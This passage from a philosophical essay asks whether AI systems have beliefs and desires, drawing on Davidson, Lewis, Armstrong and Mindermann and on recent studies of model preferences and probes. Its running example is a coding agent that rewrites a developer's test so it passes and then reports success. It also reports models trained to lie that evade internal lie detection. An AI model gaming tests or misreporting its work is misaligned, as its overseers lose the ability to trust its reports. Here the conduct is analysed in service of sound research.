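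As Roden admits, once we give up criteria for agency, his definition of a posthuman no longer gives us any way to tell when one has appeared. The definition referred to agents in order to exclude discarded phones, and it can't exclude them if nothing determines what an agent is. Without conditions for applying the word "agent", we also no longer know what we would be claiming if we said that some agents could lie beyond human understanding, and no evidence could count for or against that claim.

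Roden's conclusion that we can assess posthumans ethically only after they exist also raises a practical problem. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it disquieting that we might not realise we were creating posthumans until we had done so, and adds that we can't take precautions against a technology we can't identify. That is a reason to keep some criterion, even a rough one. Someone who accepts functional autonomy as a criterion can at least watch for machines that have begun to secure their own power and repairs without human help. She can also decide not to build such a machine because she can't predict what it would do, even if she doesn't know what it would be like.

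### Contents that no human language expresses

A less drastic possibility is that a system's states have definite contents that we have no words for. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) argues that AI systems could be like this. Suppose people in some community are dying younger than they used to and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and much else. It identifies a crucial factor, which it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, or it might be something that doesn't fit any category we have.

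In this case we at least know that the system is sorting things into a category. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that draws maps and is free to redesign its own methods. It might adopt stranger and stranger projections and combine space, time and politics in a single layout, until we could no longer recognise the result as a map.

Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a language that nobody could translate, and his followers may say that radical interpretation will always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever think it could fail in two ways. We might see that a creature was sorting objects intelligently, guided by beliefs and desires, but find that none of our categories matched its sorting. Or the interpreter might be unable to begin, because a system could have contents without having the beliefs and desires she looks for. The first case is persuasive, but Davidson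 could accept much of it, since an interpreter who understands most of what a system does can discover that it uses a category she lacks. The second case is a more serious challenge to him, but also more speculative.

A system might also be alien in how its outputs get their meanings. On one well-known theory, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because our use of it goes back to him through a chain of earlier uses. *Metasemantics* is the study of facts like this, which make words mean what they do. Cappelen and Dever point out that such facts depend on how we happen to behave. If we had ignored the history of names and used each one for whoever best fitted our descriptions, names would have got their meanings differently. An AI system's outputs might get theirs in a way that no human language does, even if what they mean is familiar.

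This view can't let us find meaning wherever we like. Cappelen and Dever imagine somebody who claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing, on the grounds that rocks say this by having quartz crystals at the upper left. They use recessions to explain the mistake. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so creatures without banks or jobs could still have one if their bartering slowed down, but not just because they all needed haircuts. Similarly, we should ask what contents are *for*, such as explaining what a system does and assessing how well it does it, and the crystals don't help with either.

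The comparison also suggests an answer to Charybdis. We can extend a concept to cases unlike our own by asking what role it plays. We could extend "agent" in the same way if we can say what its role is. Cappelen and Dever admit that this method might fail too. If an AI system did nothing comparable to acting or weighing evidence, we would have to look for a still more general likeness, and we might not find one.

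They describe two ways of dealing with alien contents. We can *bridge* the gap by finding the closest thing we can say. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", since one reports a pain and the other expresses it, but for many purposes either will do. Or we can *integrate* the new content into our own language. If we define "gloobish" as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", we only point to the feature from outside. To use the word as the system does, we would have to mean the feature itself, which requires knowing how the system's own signals get their meaning.

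A system with alien contents is very different from one with no contents that anyone could interpret. If a system sorts things into gloobish and not gloobish, there is a fact about what belongs in each group, and the system can make mistakes. People may learn to predict its verdicts from examples before they can say what the examples have in common. No description of what a fast-changing hyperplastic believes or wants stays true long enough to be useful, and a rock has no contents at all.

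Alien contents don't make a system an agent, since it might find a strange pattern and do nothing about it. But suppose a system tried to make the world less gloobish. It might treat certain patients, scare off certain birds and ignore others that looked exactly the same. An observer could easily conclude that it was acting at random, but she could test this by undoing its work and seeing whether it came back to the same birds. If it did, it would be an agent whose goal she couldn't put into words, though she would still have learned a lot about it. This case is more believable than the hyperplastic.

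### The test-editing agent

By Roden's standards, the test-editing agent isn't posthuman, because it runs on computers people pay for and works on tasks people give it. It has little functional autonomy, so on his earlier criterion it is barely an agent. It isn't hyperplastic either. It can rewrite the developer's files, but nothing in the example suggests that it can rewrite itself. His later position includes no criterion for deciding whether it is an agent.

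The developer's system learned from an enormous amount of human text, and it reports in English that the test now passes. Cappelen and Dever warn that English form doesn't guarantee English content. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model trained on web pages from the Common Crawl archive. Ordinary linguistic conventions may fix the meaning of its sentences, or what it means by "snow is white" may depend on how the archive extracts and stores text. They offer the second idea only as a possibility, and it needs support just as the claim about the rock does. Somebody would have to show how the archive's methods help to explain what the system does with its sentences.

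If the test-editing agent uses "passes" differently from the developer, it most likely applies the word to any run that ends without an error message, even when the program is incorrect. She can check this by giving it a broken program that fails silently and asking whether the test passed. If it says yes, she has found a misunderstanding, but one she can describe in English, so what the agent means by "passes" isn't beyond human understanding.

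Training on human text makes familiar contents more likely, because the distinctions people draw help a system predict what they write. It doesn't rule out unfamiliar contents. The system may have picked up patterns in code that no programmer has named, and some of these may influence which tests it edits. Cappelen and Dever describe present AI systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien", because people built them to do things people find useful, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones. If the developer can't make sense of a particular edit, she should first suspect an ordinary misunderstanding or a bad habit. She would have reason to suspect an alien goal only if the edits kept following a pattern that she could learn to predict but not describe.

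## Whether rationality alone fixes what a system believes and wants

The standards of reason leave open a great deal about what a system believes and wants, so an interpreter needs something more, and the views differ over what that is. If those standards were enough, a Martian and a human who watched the same system could reach the same answer without either assuming that it resembled them. Agents would then have to make sense, but not by any standard peculiar to humans.

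### One choice, many explanations

Suppose a system can have either a voucher for a taxi ride, valid only if it rains, or something worth 0.9 to it whatever the weather. It takes the voucher. Perhaps it gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values a ride in the rain at 2, which makes the voucher worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Or perhaps it gives rain a probability of 0.25 and values the ride at 4, which also makes the voucher worth 1. We can infer from its choice only that the probability times the value is more than 0.9.

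Ramsey's method of comparing bets seems to offer a way out, but it assumes that each prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. Reason doesn't require this, and a taxi ride really is worth more in the rain. Without the assumption, we can turn the first explanation into the second by halving the probability of rain and doubling the value of everything the system might have in the rain. The probability of dry weather rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so we multiply the value of everything in dry weather by 2/3 to compensate. The sure thing is now worth 1.8 in the rain and 0.6 in the dry, and

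0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.9,

as before. The same goes for every other bet on the weather, so no series of choices could tell the two explanations apart. Watching the system learn wouldn't help either. A forecast of rain would raise both probabilities, and if the system follows Bayes' rule, the two explanations will still rank all its options in the same order.

The philosopher David Lewis proved a more general result in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He assumed that a person gives each possible world a probability and a score, and does whatever has the highest expected score given her evidence. If she has the same evidence and does the same things in a group of worlds, her behaviour depends only on the group's total probability and average score. An interpreter can therefore swap the worlds within the group without changing any prediction.

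For example, a group might contain two worlds that look the same to her. In one, strangers lead ordinary lives, but in the other they suffer horribly whenever she isn't looking. On the obvious interpretation, she gives the ordinary world a probability of 0.99 and a score of 10, and the horrible one a probability of 0.01 and a score of −100. The average is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If we swap the two worlds' probabilities and scores, she is almost certain that strangers are suffering and is pleased about it, but the average is still 8.9. Lewis admitted that his model leaves out a lot, including people's limited ability to reason, but he doubted that a more realistic one would remove the problem.

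### A goal and its opposite

Both examples assume that the system reasons perfectly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a machine could learn about people's goals by watching them, given that people make systematic mistakes. They divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what the person does in every situation. The explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

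Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy from the start, so that more watching couldn't help. Even then, every possible reward function fits with some planner, since one planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. And any explanation that fits has an opposite that fits equally well. Let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then plans as *p* would. Then

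(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

A chess engine that wants to win and always chooses the best move behaves exactly like one that wants to lose and always chooses the move least likely to make it lose.

Preferring the simpler explanation does little to rule out the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The reversed explanation needs little more than two extra minus signs, so its program is about as short as the original's. (They exclude programming languages rigged so that a single character could stand for either explanation.) Counting the time a program takes to run, as Orseau and colleagues suggested for a related problem, wouldn't help much either, because reversing a sign takes almost no time.

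Worse, the simplest explanations include some absurd ones. In one, the person has no goals and her planner contains her whole policy. In another, her goal at each moment is to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever scores highest at that moment. We end up with the first if we penalise only complicated goals, and with the second if we penalise only complicated planners.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not claim to prove, that any explanation we would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify when and how badly people err. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

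Charity rules out the interpretation that a chess engine wants to lose using only the standards of reason, because a system that always errs isn't largely rational. But it can't rule out the interpretation that a person's goal is to do exactly what she does, since she would then achieve her goal perfectly. If we insisted on perfect rationality, we would have to say that people with high social security numbers want to pay more for chocolate. We therefore have to allow for some mistakes, and the demand for rationality doesn't tell us which choices to count as mistakes.

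People have the same difficulty with one another. In the usual version of the economist Maurice Allais's problem, most people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Let *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>5</sub> be the values of £1 million and £5 million, with nothing worth 0. The first preference requires 0.11*u*<sub>1</sub> to be greater than 0.10*u*<sub>5</sub>, and the second requires it to be smaller. Either these people are making a mistake, or they want something besides money, such as to avoid regretting giving up a certain fortune. Armstrong and Mindermann report that people in a 1974 study disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after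 hearing an argument.

Still, people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Their paper also cites a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so some of these assumptions may come from the practices of a particular community, though others may be common to all humans.

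### Assuming that the other is like us

Quine explained interpretation by empathy: the interpreter imagines herself in the other person's situation. Zilhão (2003) argues in *From Radical Translation to Radical Interpretation and Back* that Davidson was wrong to replace empathy with a theory of rational choice. He points out that we can't test whether people follow the theory by measuring their beliefs and desires, because the measurement assumes that they do. When psychologists instead tested the theory's basic axioms, people often violated them.

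One axiom forbids circular preferences, but Zilhão cites experiments by Amos Tversky in which people have them. For example, a woman looking for a flat might take the cheaper of any two, unless the rents differ by less than £50, in which case she takes the larger.

| | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A | £900 | 40 m² |
| Flat B | £940 | 50 m² |
| Flat C | £980 | 60 m² |

Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats. She prefers B to A and C to B, because each is larger than the last and costs only £40 more. But she prefers A to C, because it is £80 cheaper. No assignment of values to the flats fits all three preferences, yet we can easily understand that she wants somewhere cheap and roomy. So an interpreter who relies on decision theory alone may find no explanation for behaviour that an ordinary person understands at once.

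The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity in 1973 as an alternative to charity. In Lander University's summary, the interpreter starts by assuming that the other person's beliefs relate to reality much as ours do. Suppose a visitor looks at a hall clock that stopped an hour ago. Under a crude form of charity, which treats him as right as often as possible, we would interpret him as believing the correct time. Under Grandy's principle, we would interpret him as believing the time on the clock, because we would believe that in his place.

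This brings human norms back in by assuming that the system's psychology is like ours. The principle works well among humans because they really are psychologically alike, but it is less reliable for the test-editing agent. A developer who asks herself why *she* would rewrite a test might think of a deadline, boredom or fear of looking incompetent, and none of these need apply to the system. She does better when she asks what the system could have known, for example whether the files it read contained any sign that the test was out of date.

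### Limits on what anyone could want

Lewis also thought that an interpreter needs assumptions about what is reasonable. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, identifies three kinds. Some concern basic desires, since craving a saucer of mud for no further reason would be unintelligible. Others concern which hypotheses someone finds plausible before she has any evidence. The rest concern contents. For example, we should assume that someone wants a long life, rather than a long life if she was born on any day but Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if she was born on a Monday.

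Only the first kind of assumption, about basic desires, clearly depends on human psychology. Elliott thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires from ours. Assumptions about which hypotheses are plausible look more like standards of reason, since anyone who expected the world to change completely tomorrow would find it hard to learn from experience.

Lewis meant the third kind to be independent of humans. He believed that some properties are objectively more natural than others, in that things which share them really are alike, and that our interest in a property doesn't make it natural. On his view, someone who sees a plus sign intends to add, not to follow the "quus" rule that Kripke invented, because adding is the same procedure for all numbers, while quus switches to a different one for large numbers. Addition can "win by default", but to intend quus she would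 have to think or say something that pointed towards it.

If Lewis is right about natural properties, a Martian interpreter would use the same assumption, and we could apply it to machines. But the assumption doesn't solve the other problems, because losing at chess is no less natural a goal than winning, and a probability of 0.25 is as natural as one of 0.5. The assumption also creates a presumption against contents like "gloobish", although a system that kept returning to the same patients and birds would overcome that presumption.

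The saucer of mud comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in *Intention* (1957) that we can't understand a want unless the person can say what seems good about having the thing. We understand a man who wants the mud because he likes its river smell, but not one who says he doesn't want it for anything and sees nothing good in it. Davidson was more lenient. He held that the paint-drinker's urge explains what the man does, even though the man never thought drinking paint worthwhile.

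Whether Anscombe's demand brings in human norms depends on who must be able to see the wanted thing as good. If we must, agents have to resemble us in what they value. If only the agent must, the demand is much weaker, and something quite unlike us could meet it. But then we need to know what a machine regards as good, which is what we were trying to find out. Using what its designers regard as good instead would bring in human purposes.

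### Looking inside the system

When Lewis (1974) first set out the problem, he imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles. She also knew Karl's physical history and how some physical facts depended on others. Lewis still thought she needed principles for getting from these facts to Karl's beliefs and desires. Knowing exactly how a machine works is therefore not enough to determine what it believes and wants, but it can rule out some interpretations.

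Suppose engineers find a stored number, 0.5, inside the system that took the taxi voucher. It rises when the forecast is for rain, and the system also uses it to decide whether to close the windows. They find another number, 2, that rises when the walk home is longer but doesn't change with the forecast. This favours the first explanation, because probabilities should change with the evidence and values should change with how useful the prize is. The engineers have used the standards of reason without assuming that the system is like a human.

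The reversed goal is harder to eliminate in this way. Some programs maximise a reward and others minimise a cost, and a program that stores −3 and minimises can behave exactly like one that stores 3 and maximises. So we can't tell from the stored numbers which outcome the program wants. A natural rule is that a program wants whatever it achieves more reliably when it has better information and more time to plan. A chess engine wins more often when it has more time, so by this rule it wants to win. The rule is good, and a non-human interpreter could use it, but it is still a form of charity because it assumes that a system's planning serves its goals.

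Ellis explains that, for Davidson, if several theories make a person equally rational, there is no further fact about which one is right, because each captures everything there is to capture. This is believable when the theories differ slightly, for example if according to one a child wants a biscuit and according to the other the child wants something sweet. It is much harder to accept when according to one theory a person wants to live and according to the other she wants to die but always fails to.

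Lewis also thought that an interpreter should look beyond the individual. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) wrote that his 1974 paper had stated the problem too individualistically. As Elliott explains, Lewis had always taken a mental state such as a belief to be an inner state that typically plays a certain role in creatures of one kind. Karl might believe that he is a fool, even if nothing in his behaviour suggests it, because he is in the state that typically plays that belief's role in other humans. Comparing people shows what is typical because their faults vary, but comparing a million identical copies of an AI system helps less, since they will all have the same faults.

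Causal links can help settle what a belief is about. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejects charity and proposes that the interpreter first work out what someone perceives, and only then what they believe and mean. If rain regularly produces a certain state in a system, that state may well represent rain. An interpreter can use such links even if the system doesn't resemble us, but they are less help with desires, since people often want things that never happen.

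A system's training history offers some evidence about its desires. If training rewarded the test-editing agent for passing tests, the agent is more likely to want tests to pass. But we can't assume that a system wants exactly what its training rewarded. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, people's goals aren't the same as evolution's. It would be worse to assume that a system wants what its designers intended, because that would make human purposes the standard. The agent would then count as wanting to repair the program even as it rewrote the test.

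*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a related problem for "thought logging", the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of turning a system's internal processes into a running record of its beliefs and desires. If several sets of beliefs and desires fit the system equally well, there is no single correct record. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or defend stricter constraints. The voucher example suggests that internal evidence can considerably narrow the range of interpretations. But the engineers needed a rule for telling a probability from a value, and anyone who keeps a thought log will need similar rules.

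### Measuring others against ourselves

The philosopher Stephen Stich thinks that likeness to humans is already part of what we mean when we attribute beliefs. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) writes that we measure others "not against an idealized standard but against ourselves". To say that someone believes it is raining is, on his account, to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead *us* to say sincerely, "It is raining." The states have to be similar in several respects, including which further conclusions they lead to.

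Two of Stich's examples support this. Oscar is a safety engineer who fails to stop a dangerous operation. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning, but nobody could have known of the entailment until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the accident. Otto has memorised the rule that he must order an evacuation if the red light flashes. He sees it flash and is paying attention, but says it never occurred to him to order one. Each man failed to draw a conclusion that an ideally rational person would have drawn from the same beliefs. Yet we can easily describe Oscar's beliefs, whereas we suspect that Otto is lying or didn't really learn the rule. Stich explains the difference by saying that we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

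Stich also doubts that there is a general standard for what a creature ought to believe. Such a standard would have to determine, for example, what a frog should believe when a fly passes: that there is an insect on its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will bring it something tasty.

Dennett had already considered relaxing his assumption of perfect rationality. In a passage Stich quotes, he compares setting a permitted level of error to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves per game. He later granted that we learn a good deal about people's weaknesses from experience, but insisted that we add this knowledge to a framework of what they ought to believe.

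Dennett replied to Stich in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981). Stich had described a boy at a lemonade stand who gives the wrong change, and thought the boy had obviously made a mistake in subtraction. Dennett answered that we can't say exactly what the boy believes at that moment. We expect him to see the error as soon as someone points it out, because we think he knows the price and the value of the coins. No coherent set of beliefs both fits that expectation and explains the wrong change, so we have to explain the slip by how his mind works.

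Dennett also argued that imagining ourselves in someone else's place can't replace a theory of how minds work. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on what I know about bridges. This reply is strong for creatures very unlike us but weaker for other people, because we can often predict someone's mistake by attempting the same problem and making the same mistake ourselves.

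Stich's account of how we ordinarily talk about beliefs is plausible, but it doesn't by itself show that creatures very unlike us aren't agents. Stich says that if a creature's inferences differ greatly from ours, we will have no comfortable way of describing the content of its beliefs. The creature could still have inner states that guide what it does, and Martians who compared it with themselves might describe those states easily. In *Reply to Egan*, Stich says that attributions of content, as he understands them, are vague and depend on the context and the observer. So likeness to humans determines which creatures we can describe in our own words.

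### How much rationality does an agent need?

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the American philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that an agent must make some, but not all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that would help it get what it wants. This standard requires neither perfect rationality nor likeness to humans. To show how far perfection is out of reach, Cherniak gave the example of someone who uses a truth table to check whether 138 independent beliefs are consistent. The table has 2<sup>138</sup> lines, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>. A machine that checked a billion billion lines a second would need hundreds of thousands of times the present age of the universe to finish. Quicker methods exist for many sets of beliefs, but no physical agent could check everything it believes against everything else.

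This answers Dennett's comparison with chess. We don't need an official number of permitted errors, any more than we need an official number of hairs to tell whether someone is bald. According to Elliott, Lewis similarly thought that agents must be more rational than irrational but need not be ideally rational.

Minimal rationality uses only the standards of reason, and a machine or a Martian could meet it. But an interpreter can't work out from it alone which inferences a particular agent will make. Cherniak recognised that this depends on what the agent finds easy. We know roughly what to expect from people, since nearly everyone can see that if today is Tuesday, tomorrow is Wednesday, and hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. For a computer, the multiplication may be trivial. If it fails to draw a conclusion that seems obvious to us, we can't tell from this alone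 whether it lacks the belief, lacks the desire or finds the step hard. We have to study the system to find out, and until then we are likely to rely on our own sense of what is obvious.

### What would settle the question

To prove that rationality alone fixes what a system believes and wants, someone would have to show that the requirements any rational interpreter would accept, together with the facts about how the system works, always leave just one interpretation, apart from harmless differences such as the scale used to measure all its values. Lewis's proof rules this out for an interpreter who asks only that beliefs and desires fit a person's behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof rules it out for one who also prefers simplicity. Neither proof covers an interpreter who can examine a machine's parts and change them one at a time.

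An experiment could test what such an interpreter can do. Engineers would build systems with a wide range of goals, including some that no human has had, and with various planning faults. One team of interpreters would assume only that the systems are minimally rational and that their parts do the jobs that belief and desire require. Another team would add assumptions about what humans usually want and how they usually err. Both teams would then predict what each system will do after the engineers repair one of its faults or give it a new way to reach its goal. The absurd explanations should lead to poor predictions, because a record of everything a system does is no guide to what it will do after a repair.

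The engineers should score the teams on these predictions rather than on whether they name the intended goal, since a system may not want what its makers intended. If the first team did as well as the second with the least human systems, that would be good evidence that interpreters don't need to assume any likeness to human psychology. If the first team failed with every system and the second succeeded only with the most human-like ones, that would support the evidential reading, at least for the methods the teams had tried. It wouldn't support the constitutive reading, because a system might still be pursuing a goal that both teams had missed.

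## Whether present AI systems have beliefs and desires

The engineers in that experiment would at least know what they had built, but nobody writes a goal into a large language model, the kind of program that writes text for a chatbot or a coding agent. Its developers train it on human writing and then on examples and rewards, and any beliefs or desires it has arose during that training.

What would count as evidence that an AI system has beliefs and desires depends on what beliefs and desires are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini order the main theories by how much they require. *Dispositionalists* hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Like interpretationists, they look to what a system does and would do. *Representationalists* also require an internal state that represents what the system believes and helps cause its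 behaviour, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they disagree about what else is needed. A smaller group thinks that beliefs or desires involve conscious experience. Researchers can test a model's choices and examine its internal workings, but neither method would satisfy this group.

### Tests of coherent choice

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, in both orders, and asked which it would prefer. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for answers that vary, and looked for the numbers that best fitted the model's choices. On their formula, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

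Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the parrot has an average value of 1, a kayak has an average value of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

No such numbers fit circular preferences, as the example of the three flats showed. If a model answered at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time.

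The developers can't have wanted some of these values. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Dennett could welcome these results, because the pattern in them is real by his criterion. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and a thousand fitted numbers are enough to predict most of the choices between them, which is far more compact than listing each choice. But the pattern is in answers to a questionnaire, and whether it extends to anything else the model does is a separate question.

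The method also makes one kind of inconsistency look like indifference. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, its answers cancel out when the order changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from Ariba Khan and others that question format substantially affects what a researcher measures.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that fitting numbers to a fixed set of choices is too easy, and that real values should carry over to new cases. Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements and made each into a ladder of seven rungs, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease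 to one that cures it. They compared every rung with each of 30 other statements 20 times. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose the version on the ladder as that version improves.

Averaged over 16 versions of various models, the choices kept to this rule in only 59.5 per cent of cases. The models could tell which rungs were better, since they picked the higher of two rungs about 97 per cent of the time when they saw the two together. Nor did size help in any regular way. Letting a model reason before it answered did help:

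| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This measure is too strict in one way, because a single small dip counts as a failure even if the choices otherwise rise steadily. It is also too lenient, because a model that ignored the rungs and always gave the same answer would never show a dip and so would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1 per cent, but its choices showed a reliable upward trend less often than any other model's. Flat choices can be coherent (you might prefer a cure for cancer to every rung of a ladder about parking), but the score doesn't distinguish this from ignoring the rungs.

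The failures were most common on religion and personal freedom and least common on saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce contradictions in what people have written. If that explains the incoherence, the models could still have values, because people who grow up among conflicting opinions often hold conflicting opinions themselves. Davidson's coherence requirement also allows such conflicts, as long as they stay local. The ladders are, however, evidence against the idea that a single fixed ranking determines all of a model's choices.

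### Choosing a task and then having to do it

The studies described so far only asked models what they would prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. One choice might be between converting 10 temperatures to Celsius and converting 20, and another between writing 10 crossword clues and writing 20. For the same amount of output, most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They most preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract reflection they produce when free to write about anything.

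Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain these preferences, since developers want models to do tedious work. The models may instead have picked them up from human writers, who complain more about alphabetising lists than about thinking up metaphors. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the models from before they were trained as assistants. Even if it is true, it doesn't count against the preferences, since people also pick up tastes from one another.

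On the question-answering tasks, more capable models had fewer circular preferences. On tasks from various occupations, no clear trend remained once Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured the option in a certain position. They also cite a study from about the same time, in which Khurram Yamin and others compared stated with revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence.

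### Rankings that don't motivate

A desire is supposed to move someone to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's rankings of outcomes move it in this way. They first fitted values to the choices of seven models by the usual procedure, and these values predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

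The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since work done after a plea to try hard beat work done without one 76.8 per cent of the time.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did respond to some promised consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their work got worse and won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. This may be because developers had trained them to avoid helping with such causes.

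Someone can also prefer an outcome without working harder for it. A translator may have firm views about which charities deserve money and still translate equally well whichever one her employer supports. The models may therefore still have preferences, but the experiment shows that a ranking from a questionnaire isn't yet half of a primary reason in Davidson's sense, because nothing so far connects it with what the model does to bring about the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman cite related work by Katarina Slama and others, in which preferences predicted what models advised about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. In Dennett's terms, the preferences are still a real pattern, but one that covers much less of the models' behaviour than the first results suggested.

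### Reading a model's internal activity

Representationalists need evidence about the inside of a model. One way to look for it is with a *probe*, a small program that learns to read a larger one. A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers and changes this list at each of its many layers. A probe receives one such list and nothing else. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

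score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

To build a probe for belief, researchers feed the model statements they know to be true or false, record the list of activations at the last word of each, and adjust the probe's weights until true statements score high and false ones score low. If the probe then classifies new statements correctly, the researchers may have found where the model represents whether a statement is true.

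A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier probe, a small neural network, and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30b. After training only on statements about other subjects, the probe classified about 82 per cent of a set of scientific statements correctly. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to about 40 per cent, and to 37 per cent at some layers.

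Guessing would have got about half of them right, so the probe was often treating a negated statement much like the original. Perhaps it had learned to detect words that usually go together. Adding negated statements about companies to its training data raised its accuracy on negated scientific statements to only 53 to 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe hadn't found a representation of truth, but not that the model had no beliefs. A probe can fail to detect beliefs that a model does have, and they regard whether a model has beliefs as largely an empirical question.

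Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for saying that an inner state represents a belief. The state should track the truth (accuracy), fit logically with the system's other such states (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and guide what the system does (use). The negation test was a test of coherence. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards to newer models. Large models did well on accuracy, but coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects. When Mendozza and Søgaard altered a model's activity along the direction a probe had found, the model's behaviour changed reliably, which is evidence of use.

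These results favour the view that language models have states that function partly as beliefs do, as a graded account would predict. They are less useful for judging what a system believes when it misleads. *Did you lie?* describes 13 models that researchers trained to say the opposite of what they appeared to believe. When a prompt told a model to lie, methods that read its internal activity caught lies better in more capable models, but every such method did much worse when the model had been trained to lie. Either the training had changed how these models represent the truth, or the methods had been picking up signs that a model was obeying an instruction to lie.

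Researchers can use the same technique to look for desires. Gilg and colleagues recorded which of two tasks a model chose to do, worked out a value for each task, and trained a probe to predict those values from the model's internal activity. For tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the measured values at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, they then added the pattern the probe had found to the activity for one task's words and subtracted it from the activity for the other's. Depending on the direction and strength of the change, the model chose a given task between about 1 and 99 per cent of the time. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

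This is better evidence of a desire than any ranking, because changing the state changes the choice, which meets half of List's condition for control. It also partly addresses the worry raised by Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, since the state affects which task the model actually carries out. But the intervention had no comparable effect in Qwen, so in that model the pattern might accompany the choices without causing them.

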